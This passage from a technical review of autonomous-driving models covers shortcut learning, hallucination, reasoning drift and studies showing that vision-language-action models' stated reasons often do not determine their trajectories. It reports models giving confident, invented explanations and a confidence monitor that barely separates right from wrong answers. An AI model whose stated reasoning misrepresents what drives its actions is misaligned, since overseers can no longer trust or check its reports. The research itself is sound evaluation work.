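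All three tests cover only the scenes that engineers choose. They can prove that a shortcut exists, but passing them does not rule out shortcuts based on cues that nobody thought to change.

### Remedies and measured gains

The oldest remedy is to train on recovery situations. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which lets the policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the policy's extra error over T steps grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Asking a person for the right action at every moment is impractical on the road, so *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses the moments when a human driver takes over. It also adds varied trajectories to the training, which raised the success rate in 594 simulated scenarios from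 73.2% to 81.5%. Generating more variations for each example lowered the rate to 78.6%.

Recovery data help a network avoid a shortcut only if they break the link between the cue and the action. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed their expert's steering and trained a network on the expert's corrections, but the network still got stuck after unnecessary stops because the corrections showed how to return to the lane, not how to start moving again.

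History dropout hides past positions or actions at random during training, so the network can't depend on them. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, it helped on the hill and robot tasks, though much less than their search by intervention, and it improved only one of the three Atari games. Dropout also withholds useful information, because the network may need earlier frames to judge how fast a cyclist is approaching.

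Other methods change what the network has to learn. Codevilla and colleagues made their network predict the car's speed from the image, which forces it to look for visual cues to speed. In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) gives the network one branch that plans from the scene without data on the car's own motion, and merges that branch's plan with the rest later. It reports less reliance on the shortcut, but only in open-loop tests on nuScenes. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) trains the network on signals from perception as well as the human path. It reports a driving score of 78.1 on Bench2Drive and success in 48.6% of scenarios. That is well above the usual scores of UniAD and VAD, but the benchmark's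 controller makes such comparisons uncertain.

The largest gain comes from closed-loop reinforcement learning. With the same small network, Canevaro and colleagues raised the nuPlan score from 53.6 to 90.4 by replacing imitation with practice in the simulator. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the score rose from 32.4 to 86.5. The main part of the reward depends on the distance δ between the car and the recorded driver:

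reward = exp(−δ / 3κ)

where κ is the distance that the driver covered in the last step. A policy that stays put when the driver sets off falls further behind at every step. Once the gap is ten times κ, this part of the reward is down to 0.04. Open-loop imitation would count the same failure as a few wrong frames among thousands.

During this training, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so the network was not exposed to how people respond to an unusual manoeuvre. The trained planner still cut into the oncoming lane on some turns and braked late for some obstacles. The researchers also did not run the masking or history tests that would show whether it had stopped using the old shortcuts or found less harmful ones.

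Language models may introduce new shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether these models improve closed-loop driving through causal reasoning or through shortcuts in the text, because standard driving scores don't distinguish between the two.

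## Hallucination and reasoning drift in vision-language-action models

The reason a VLA gives for its action can be false. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban street in the CARLA simulator. The model didn't finish the route in any of its four attempts, and its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model hallucinates when it describes or acts on something the sensor input doesn't support. Modular detectors also report false objects, but a VLA may add an explanation that makes the mistake sound reasonable. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may justify a wrong decision with a confident but invented explanation.

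Under this definition, a statement is a hallucination if the model lacks evidence for it, whether or not it is true. If mud covers the cameras and the model writes "the light is green", it is hallucinating even if the light is green. The same guess could cause a crash at the next junction, where the light may be red.

### Three meanings of reasoning drift

"Reasoning drift" has no settled meaning. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists seven challenges for reasoning in driving, and none of them has this name. The term could refer to at least three problems.

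A model's reasoning can drift away from the actual scene within one answer. Suppose a model describes a shadow on the road as ice, infers that oncoming cars may skid, and plans to stop. Each step follows from the one before, but the road is dry. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes this problem in general video models and calls it "visual thinking drift". An answer can also contradict itself. ORION, a VLA, describes the scene, lists objects and then gives a driving instruction. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found that these parts contradicted one another in 14.3% of the 126 ORION answers they checked, compared with less than 0.2% for the Alpamayo models.

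A model's reasoning can also change from one moment to the next, even when nothing in the scene has changed. At a junction, the text may read "turn left", then "turn right" at the next step, then "turn left" again. *VLADriveBench* describes such switching in Alpamayo. Hu and colleagues attribute inconsistent decisions over time to the short history that these models receive.

The third problem is that a model's reasoning can change under a disturbance that doesn't change the right decision. In thin haze, a model might switch from "keep distance to the car ahead" to "keep lane, the road is clear" while the car ahead is still plainly visible. The disturbance doesn't have to affect the image. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) reports that models change their answers when researchers shuffle the answer options. In *CARE Drive* (2026), a model had to decide whether to overtake while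 a vehicle was coming the other way. It almost never overtook when it could write only a few sentences, but with no length limit its overtaking rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the surrounding traffic.

Each problem needs its own test: comparing the sentences within one answer, the answers at successive moments, or the answers with and without a disturbance. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

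### How false reasons arise

A language model learns which statements are common as well as which ones fit an image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations caused by poor vision, by learned associations between objects that often occur together, and by assumptions in the question. A model that has learned that tables come with chairs may report a chair in a picture of only a table. Similarly, a driving model might report a pedestrian in an empty crosswalk.

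Such habits matter most when the visual evidence is weak. Suppose the training text for a certain kind of street describes a clear road 20 times as often as a pedestrian ahead. In good light, the image favours "pedestrian" by 200 to 1, so the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "pedestrian". In fog, the image favours "pedestrian" by only 5 to 1, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 for "clear". A model that combines the evidence in this way still assigns a 20% probability to a pedestrian being there, but that probability is lost if the model writes only "the road ahead is clear".

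An early mistake also affects what follows, because each word depends on the words before it:

P(text | images) = P(w₁ | images) · P(w₂ | images, w₁) · P(w₃ | images, w₁, w₂) · …

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second and so on. Once the model writes "clear", that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, which makes "no need to slow down" a likely continuation. According to *When Thinking Drifts*, video models tend to follow the text over the images when the two conflict.

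Training text can teach a model to guess if it describes things that the model's input images don't show. An annotator who has watched a whole clip may write "slowing because the car ahead is about to turn", although the frames given to the model show no sign of a turn. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found a similar problem in DriveLM, a driving question-and-answer dataset. Some answers, such as "turn left", were correct but depended on earlier frames, and the model received only one frame. DriveLM also draws on nuScenes, where most driving is straight. About 78.6% of DriveLM's answers about the car's own next move were "going straight", so a model that always guessed this would usually be right.

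### Plausible answers to a black image

Xie and colleagues built the DriveBench benchmark from DriveLM, balancing the answers and removing questions that depended heavily on earlier frames. It has 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. They tested 12 vision-language models, two of them specialised for driving, under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption (such as fog, snow, blur and camera failure) and completely black images.

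Corruption affected people much more than it affected most models. On questions about the car's next move, people's average score fell from 69.5 to 54.1 out of 100, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. The researchers then used black images to test whether the models were robust or had made little use of the images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice perception questions, for which random guessing would score about 33%.

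| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the seven models did almost as well without an image. The questions helped because they named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, from which a model can guess how the object is moving. The other three models did much worse, so the result doesn't hold for all vision-language models. Two of them fell well below chance, possibly because they declined to answer. That would be the right response to a black image, but it would count as an error.

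GPT-4o's written planning answers also scored almost as well with black images, falling only from 75.8 to 73.2. The grader, GPT-3.5, doesn't process images, and general advice such as keeping a safe distance fits most scenes. But the DriveLM driving model's score on prediction questions fell from 44.3 to 4.7, so some tasks did require the image.

The models could recognise some of the corruption. When a question mentioned it, for example by referring to "the snowy day", many models answered less accurately, and some replied that they couldn't determine the answer. Without a hint, they usually answered as if the image were fine. LLaVA-1.5 often identified the type of bad weather correctly when asked, but it kept answering driving questions with "going ahead" under every corruption.

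Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and results for newer ones are more mixed. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, Alpamayo's accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% in every condition. This stability is little evidence of robustness, because the questions had only two to four options and the model was not far above chance even with clean images. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, Alpamayo's accuracy fell from 50.0% with clean images to 43.6% with a partly covered lens, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 42.1% to 29.5% in glare.

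Mammen and colleagues also computed a confidence score for each answer from the model's uncertainty and its use of the image. They then measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For Alpamayo on the clean nuScenes questions, the figure was 51.7%, so a monitor that relied on this score would barely have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

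### How explanations changed in *Lost in Fog*

These benchmarks test answers to questions, so they don't show what happens to a planned path when the reasoning changes. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work for NVIDIA, measured changes in both the reasoning and the planned path. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances applied to all cameras at once. The disturbances were random pixel noise at four strengths, darkening to 40% of normal brightness, brightening to 160%, light fog (about 500 metres of visibility) and heavy fog (about 100 metres).

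| Disturbance | Explanations that changed (%) | Trajectories that moved by more than 5 m (%) | Rise in ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9 | 18.1 | 0.06 |
| Noise, strength 10 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 0.01 |
| Bright | 31.9 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8 | 47.3 | 0.09 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 0.07 |
| Dark | 39.0 | 51.7 | 0.05 |
| Noise, strength 50 | 45.4 | 61.0 | 0.15 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 0.30 |

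The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs of runs, or 34%. In those pairs, the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The medians were 15.4 and 2.2 metres.

These distances are easy to misread because they are not averages over the trajectory. The paper defines the deviation as

deviation = √( Σ ‖disturbed position at step t − clean position at step t‖² )

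where the sum runs over all 64 points. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical distance per point, which is about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The 5-metre threshold, which the paper uses to label a change unsafe, corresponds to only about 0.6 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that such a deviation could carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, but by their own formula it would usually be much too small.

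The amount of changed text only moderately predicted the amount of changed motion. Similarity in meaning correlated with the deviation at −0.54, and word overlap correlated with it at a magnitude of 0.45. Whether the text had changed at all correlated at 0.53, so measuring the extent of the change added little. One reason is that the explanations are short, and a few words can reverse the decision. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" score above 0.85 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, but only the first calls for slowing down behind another car. An explanation can also be heavily reworded and still describe the same manoeuvre.

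The paper also found that disturbances which changed more explanations moved the trajectories further on average, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is across averages for the eight disturbances, so it doesn't mean that a changed explanation predicts the motion in a single clip almost perfectly.

Chance may explain part of the gap between 21.8 and 4.1 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run and conclude that chance played no part. But the model uses random numbers first to choose its words and then to generate a trajectory. If the disturbed run produces a longer explanation, the trajectory may start from different random numbers, and the model may pick another reasonable path even if the fog did no harm. The small rises in ADE are consistent with this, since the trajectories moved a lot without getting much further from the human driver's path. Running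 the clean clips with several seeds would show how large the effect is.

The fog could also have disturbed the text and the trajectory separately. To find out whether the text controls the trajectory, researchers have to replace the text while keeping the images the same.

### Omissions, paraphrases and changes of mind

Hallucination rates are not comparable between studies that define hallucination differently. For example, a model might write "keeping lane on a dry road" when both details are true but a pedestrian is standing in the lane. The text omits the object that should decide what the car does. This omission is not a hallucination as defined here, but *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) would count it as one, along with invented objects and wrong object counts. If a study doesn't count omissions, a model can lower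 its hallucination rate by writing less.

Reporting omissions separately, as *VLADriveBench* does, is more useful. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian in 25% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 76%. An omission is a failure only if the object matters to the decision. Alpamayo mentioned a stopped car in the next lane less often as it approached the car, which is reasonable because the car wasn't in its way. If the model had written "nothing ahead needs attention" with the pedestrian in its lane, that would have been a hallucination rather than an omission.

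Rewording an explanation is not drift if the reason and the action stay the same, as when "slow down for the car ahead" becomes "brake because the lead vehicle is close". *Lost in Fog* counts any difference in wording as a change, but reports that paraphrases were rare, on the grounds that 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action word or referred to a different object. Some of these could still be paraphrases, since replacing "slow down" with "brake" also changes an action word.

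A change in a model's reasoning is justified if something relevant in the scene has changed. If a traffic light turns amber, "proceed" should become "stop", and it would be dangerous for the model to keep writing "proceed". A disturbance such as fog can also justify a change. A careful driver slows down when visibility is only 100 metres, so some of the changed explanations in heavy fog may have been correct. ADE can't identify them, because the recorded driver wasn't driving in the added fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that caution may account for part of the moderate rises in ADE.

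### Remedies and remaining failures

One remedy is to train a model to mark the objects that support its answer. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this together with training to decline questions that the evidence can't answer. They wrote two versions of each test item, one with enough evidence and one without. For instance, a question about whether a car is moving might come with earlier frames in the first version and without them in the second. The model should answer the first and decline the second.

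Before training, the best model, Gemma-4-12B, handled both versions of a question correctly 44% of the time and answered without enough evidence in 30% of cases. Training on paired examples raised the first figure to 81% and cut the second to 0.4%. Adding training with marked objects raised the share of questions for which the model located all the relevant objects from 50% to 73%, but raised success on both versions only from 81% to 82%. The model therefore learned when to decline mostly from the paired examples.

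Even the best version of Gemma met all the requirements for only 63% of questions. The 0.4% may also be optimistic, because where the missing evidence was an earlier frame or another camera view, the model could have learned to decline whenever it received fewer images. The paper includes checks for shortcuts, but its training and test scenes all come from nuScenes. A driving model also can't only decline, because the car is already moving and needs some other safe plan.

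*GRAVA* (2026) builds grounding into a VLA by linking scene evidence, reasoning and action in one sequence. It reports the best score among models of its type on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, but a driving score doesn't measure how often the reasoning was false.

Another approach is to train on explanations that name the cause of a decision, as NVIDIA does with Alpamayo. In the CARLA tests with a pedestrian in the lane, both Alpamayo versions mentioned nonexistent things in 17 to 21% of cases. ORION did so in 50 to 72%, although it had trained on CARLA data and Alpamayo hadn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of causal explanations, because the models also differ in design and in the rest of their training. Alpamayo R1 still mentioned nonexistent things in about 40% of cases at medium range when a car was stopped in the next lane. In *Lost in Fog*, preventing Alpamayo R1 from writing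 explanations raised its average ADE from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, but this measures the benefit of writing explanations during driving, not of training on them.

Some methods need no retraining. Mammen and colleagues tried one that strengthens the parts of an image the model's attention picks out. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the driving theory questions by about 7 points, with or without corruption, but lowered it by 1 to 4 points on questions about distances and directions. They attribute the loss to the method's lack of added information about how a scene changes over time. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) collects descriptions of a scene from several models and keeps the one closest to what they have in common. This picked a description free of hallucinations 87% of the time, but it can't remove an error most of the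 models share.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose, but haven't tested, a check over time that would raise an alarm when the explanation changes and the scene doesn't. The alarm they tested compares the explanations for the clean and disturbed versions of the same clip, which a car can't do because it has no clean version. That alarm detected 65% of the trajectory changes above their 5-metre threshold and went off in 10% of the other cases. If a check over time had the same false-alarm rate and ran ten times a second, it would raise about one false alarm a second. It would also miss any hallucination that stays the same from frame to frame, such as LLaVA-1.5's constant "going ahead".

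## When the stated reasoning does not determine the trajectory

A VLA can write "slowing for the pedestrian" and then brake without the sentence influencing the braking. Its action head also receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, which may be enough to compute the trajectory. This is one form of reasoning-action decoupling, in which the trajectory either does not depend on the model's stated reasoning or contradicts it.

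The definition combines dependence and agreement, which need different tests. The trajectory depends on the reasoning if changing only the reasoning text changes the trajectory. It agrees with the reasoning if both describe the same manoeuvre, which an engineer can check in an ordinary log.

Text and trajectory can agree even when the trajectory doesn't depend on the text. Suppose the text says to brake for a pedestrian, but the action head ignores it and brakes because the images show the pedestrian. The car would then brake even if the text said "the road is clear". A trajectory can also depend on the text and still disagree with it. If a model would normally steer 60 centimetres to the right, and the words "nudge left" shift its path 30 centimetres to the left, the car still moves 30 centimetres to the right.

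### One image, two effects

In *Lost in Fog*, trajectories moved much further in the runs where the explanation had changed. Text that steers the car would produce this pattern, but so would a model in which the image affects the text and the trajectory separately:

image → explanation

image → trajectory

Suppose fog hides the car ahead in 30 of 100 clips. In those 30, the explanation changes from "keep distance" to "keep lane", and the planned speed rises because the action head no longer detects the car either. In the other 70, neither the explanation nor the trajectory changes. The trajectory therefore changes every time the explanation does. But if a researcher swapped the explanations by hand in the clear versions of the clips, no trajectory would change. In the notation used earlier for the brake light, P(path moves | text changed) = 1, whereas P(path moves | do(change text)) = 0.

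An alarm triggered by changes in the explanation would work well in this example, even though the text does not influence the trajectory. But it would miss any error that begins in the action head, because the explanation would stay the same.

### Editing the reasoning of four models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST (2026) directly tested whether the trajectory depends on the stated reasoning in the released versions of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model compute a trajectory from the edited text with the same images, motion data and random seed.

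Three of the edits changed the stated decision. In the first, a language model rewrote it, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". The second used a template to negate it, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the path was clear. The third inserted a decision from another scene. Two other edits removed the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

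Any rewording can disturb a trajectory a little, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the trajectory after the change and the one from the model's own text. For scale, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved the trajectory. The table gives all these effects in metres. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

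| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
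| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changed decisions. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three, and its response to the rewritten decision was the largest effect of changed content in any model, at 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras.

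That percentage does not mean that the text makes a fifth of the decision. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by only 3.3 metres on average, probably because the model can still extend the car's recent motion. How far the trajectory should move when a model follows the text also depends on the scene. Reversing a half-metre nudge moves the path by about a metre at most. But if a car travelling at 10 m/s keeps its speed instead of braking at 3 m/s², its positions over 6.4 seconds differ from the braking plan by about 18 metres on average. An average effect of 0.64 metres could therefore come from a few scenes in which the text determined the trajectory and many in which it had no effect.

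The subtraction can also understate the effect. If the rewording moves a path by one metre and the new meaning moves it another metre at a right angle, the total shift is about 1.4 metres. Subtracting the one metre due to rewording leaves a calculated effect of only 0.4 metres.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning moved the trajectory no further than paraphrasing that reasoning did. The model could evidently plan much the same path without its explanation, but a wrong explanation could still change the path.

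### Left in words, right on the road

Manalu and colleagues tested agreement without editing anything, by taking the scenes in which a model announced a move to the left or right and checking whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), both close to the 50% expected by chance.

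AutoVLA's path usually agrees with its text but depends little on the text's content. Alpamayo 1.5's path depends more on the content, but often ends on the side opposite the one given in the text. AutoVLA's agreement may be high partly because the model also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without either influencing the other.

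The Alpamayo figures may overstate the problem. The paper's examples for these models are small nudges around trucks and barriers, and a car that nudges left can be back in its lane by the end of the trajectory. If the road bends right, the endpoint lies to the right even if the car nudged left. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" endpoints were 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests real turns, while Alpamayo 1.5's were one centimetre apart. A fairer test would measure sideways movement relative to the lane throughout the manoeuvre.

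The researchers also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, using software that fills in the background, and ran the model again. The new explanations never mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. However, the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first announced a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it announced a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

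### The decoupling hypothesis

Before the KAIST study, *More Than Meets the Eye* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, driving VLAs trained in the usual way produce reasoning as a by-product and plan the trajectory mostly from the text input that lists the car's speed, past positions and route.

To test it, they built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan and trained versions of the same model with different inputs removed. In closed-loop simulation over three seconds, the version that wrote reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100. A version without reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.5. When they kept the images and reasoning but removed the motion and route data, the score fell to 79.2.

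The result for the version without images also limits what the test can show. Most of these scenes are apparently so predictable that a planner can do well without images, as Ego-MLP does on nuScenes. Reasoning about pedestrians and traffic lights can therefore do little to improve the score.

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Their paper reports this test, although Manalu and colleagues write that the study never edited a fixed model's reasoning. The score is a coarse measure, because two different paths can earn the same score.

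Two further experiments changed the motion data instead. In the first, the researchers added a false sideways speed, equal to a share s of the car's real speed v, and computed

ratio = shift of the path's endpoint / (s · v · T)

where T is the length of the plan in seconds. A ratio of 1 means that the endpoint moved exactly as far as the false speed would carry the car. For a car at 10 m/s with s = 0.1, that is 3 metres in three seconds. The measured ratio at s = 0.1 was 2.17, so the model overreacted to the false number although its images contradicted it. In the second experiment, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement. In every case they inspected, the model reasoned correctly for one direction and then planned a path in the other.

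Song and colleagues' evidence from attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes inside the network, is less clear. While the model generated the path, the final layer gave 27% of its attention to the motion and route data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. But 19% is a substantial share, and the reasoning received more attention than the motion and route data in the shallow and middle layers they measured. Attention is also a poor guide to influence, so the edits are stronger evidence.

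Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between the stated reasoning and the trajectory in these experiments. The reward depended only on position, speed and output format, not on whether the reasoning matched the trajectory. The hypothesis therefore held under this kind of reinforcement learning, but the experiments did not test it under training that rewards consistency.

### Knowing what matters in a scene

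A model's reasoning can also fail earlier, by naming the wrong causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by sorting the visible objects in a scene into three groups. Suppose a car approaches a green light while a pedestrian waits beside the crosswalk and another car is parked on the shoulder. The light is active, because the approaching car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is dormant, because she would affect the car only if she stepped out. The parked car is a distractor.

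An object is defined as active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it is not active but a single feasible change within half a second could make it active. All other visible objects are distractors.

The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would have kept going if the light had been red. It also has 1,000 counterfactual trajectories, which describe what the car should do in a changed version of the scene.

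Language models produced most of this material. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the causal graph of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the valid graphs. Nine in ten of their edits changed an object's group, usually from cause to distractor. In a later audit, an independent annotator disagreed with only 3 of 365 answers, so the final labels seem consistent. The trajectories are less certain. The researchers discarded 177 of 1,177 candidates because they collided or left the permitted lanes, but a feasible path is not necessarily the one a driver would have taken, and recordings cannot show which path that would have been.

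Of the 13 models tested, Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model for physical scenes, did best, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which Chembu and colleagues describe as sharing its language backbone, scored 36.9%. Some of that gap may come from answer format, since the scoring counted unparseable answers as wrong. Models could also answer correctly while giving almost no reasoning. ORION answered 57% of the questions correctly, but two AI judges gave its explanations an average score of 0.19 out of 2.

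Accuracy on the questions and error in ordinary trajectory planning were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that language and planning are decoupled, but with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The trajectory errors also depend on whether a model has a dedicated output for paths or writes coordinates as text. A comparison between models also cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its own reasoning.

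The counterfactual trajectories bear more directly on that question. When the prompt described a changed scene, ORION's path stayed practically the same in 98.7% of cases. ImpromptuVLA overreacted, and its error in the forward-looking cases was 4.5 times its usual error. WiseAD did best, moving in the right direction in 49% of cases. But the images still showed the original scene, and a car whose cameras show a green light should not brake because the prompt describes a red one. A model that keeps the same path has failed to answer the hypothetical, but it has not necessarily driven badly.

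### Two results for Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that prescribed incompatible manoeuvres. The trajectory did not change at all, even when they masked parts of the input, but the KAIST edits moved the same model's trajectory by about half a metre on average.

The most likely reason is the number of scenes. Chembu and colleagues used one scene, which they call an existence proof, and they limit their conclusion to it. The KAIST average comes from 349 driving events with three random seeds each, and it could hold even if the trajectory did not move in many of them.

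Differences between the inputs may also have affected the results. Alpamayo 1.5 normally receives four frames covering 0.4 seconds, and PhysicalAI-AV supplies that format. CausalDriveBench builds on nuScenes frames half a second apart, which could make the model behave unusually.

A third possibility is that the language model never processed the new text. Alpamayo's action head reads the language model's stored internal state rather than the words themselves, so unprocessed text cannot affect the path. A completely unchanged trajectory is therefore convincing evidence that the text was irrelevant only if some other text is shown to change the trajectory. The KAIST study's results show this, and its paraphrases separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. The study is the better guide to the model's average behaviour, while the single scene shows that the text can be irrelevant in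 a particular case.

### Designs and rewards that tighten the link

In some architectures, the trajectory cannot depend on the stated reasoning. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their tests because its planning head does not use the reasoning. Alpamayo's action head does receive the reasoning, so it can influence the trajectory, but only if training makes the model use it.

*Alpamayo-R1* includes a consistency term in its reward to try to make the planned path match the stated decision. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the decision in the text. This term is 1 if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't identify a decision.

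Before reinforcement learning, the consistency score was 0.62. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning raised the explanations' score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but lowered consistency to 0.53 and made the trajectories slightly less accurate. With both rewards, consistency rose to 0.85 and ADE fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres. Training only for better explanations can therefore make them match the driving less closely.

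The gain in agreement between the stated reasoning and the trajectory does not necessarily mean that the trajectory depends on the reasoning. A model can earn the reward by choosing a path internally and then writing a sentence to match. The experiment also used the small version of the model, not the released one. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 did. This might explain why only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to every changed decision, but its poor result on left and right shows no similar gain in agreement.

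In *DRIFT*, Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement to expect between the stated reasoning and the trajectory when the trajectory does not depend on the reasoning. Their planner can take its reasoning input from a small language model or from a faster module trained to imitate that model's internal state. For comparison, they built a decoupled variant in which the language model learned from the same explanations but the planner never received them.

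| Agreement between text and action (%) | DRIFT | Decoupled variant | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, Bench2Drive | 93.2 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| Direction, Bench2Drive | 85.2 | 85.0 | 73.9 |
| Speed, NAVSIM | 79.4 | 76.0 | 33.3 |
| Direction, NAVSIM | 89.4 | 88.9 | 33.3 |

A planner that never received the text agreed with it on speed in 87% of cases, because the planner and the text generator had learned from the same expert driver. Giving the planner the text raised agreement by six percentage points on speed and by almost nothing on direction. A consistency score of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that the trajectory depends on the stated reasoning, unless researchers also report the score of a decoupled version of the same model.

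DRIFT scored almost the same on Bench2Drive without the language model (95.97) as with the model running at every frame (96.06). Running the model at every second frame raised the score to 97.03, with the clearest gain in situations such as unprotected left turns. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues chose that rate on the same benchmark and call the gain only indicative.

There is better evidence that reasoning can improve a trajectory. On difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports a minADE of 0.868 metres for a model trained with explanations and 0.994 metres for one trained on trajectories alone. Part of this improvement may come from training on explanations rather than from writing them while driving. But *Lost in Fog* found that stopping the released model from writing explanations also made its trajectories less accurate, so the text itself seems to contribute in that model.

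Another approach is to make the reasoning easier to check. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) has its model fill in structured fields, which are easier than free text to turn into constraints that a program can verify. The reward uses a rule to compare these fields with the final manoeuvre, so it also measures agreement between the two.

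### A lost check or a hazard of its own

Reasoning text that is decoupled from the trajectory does no harm if the trajectory is safe. The model is then about as safe, and about as hard to inspect, as an end-to-end network that produces no text. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that an internal forecast no person can read may still help a car avoid collisions. In their view, the text's main weakness is its loose connection to the action, which lets a model justify a path that its stated reasoning did not produce.

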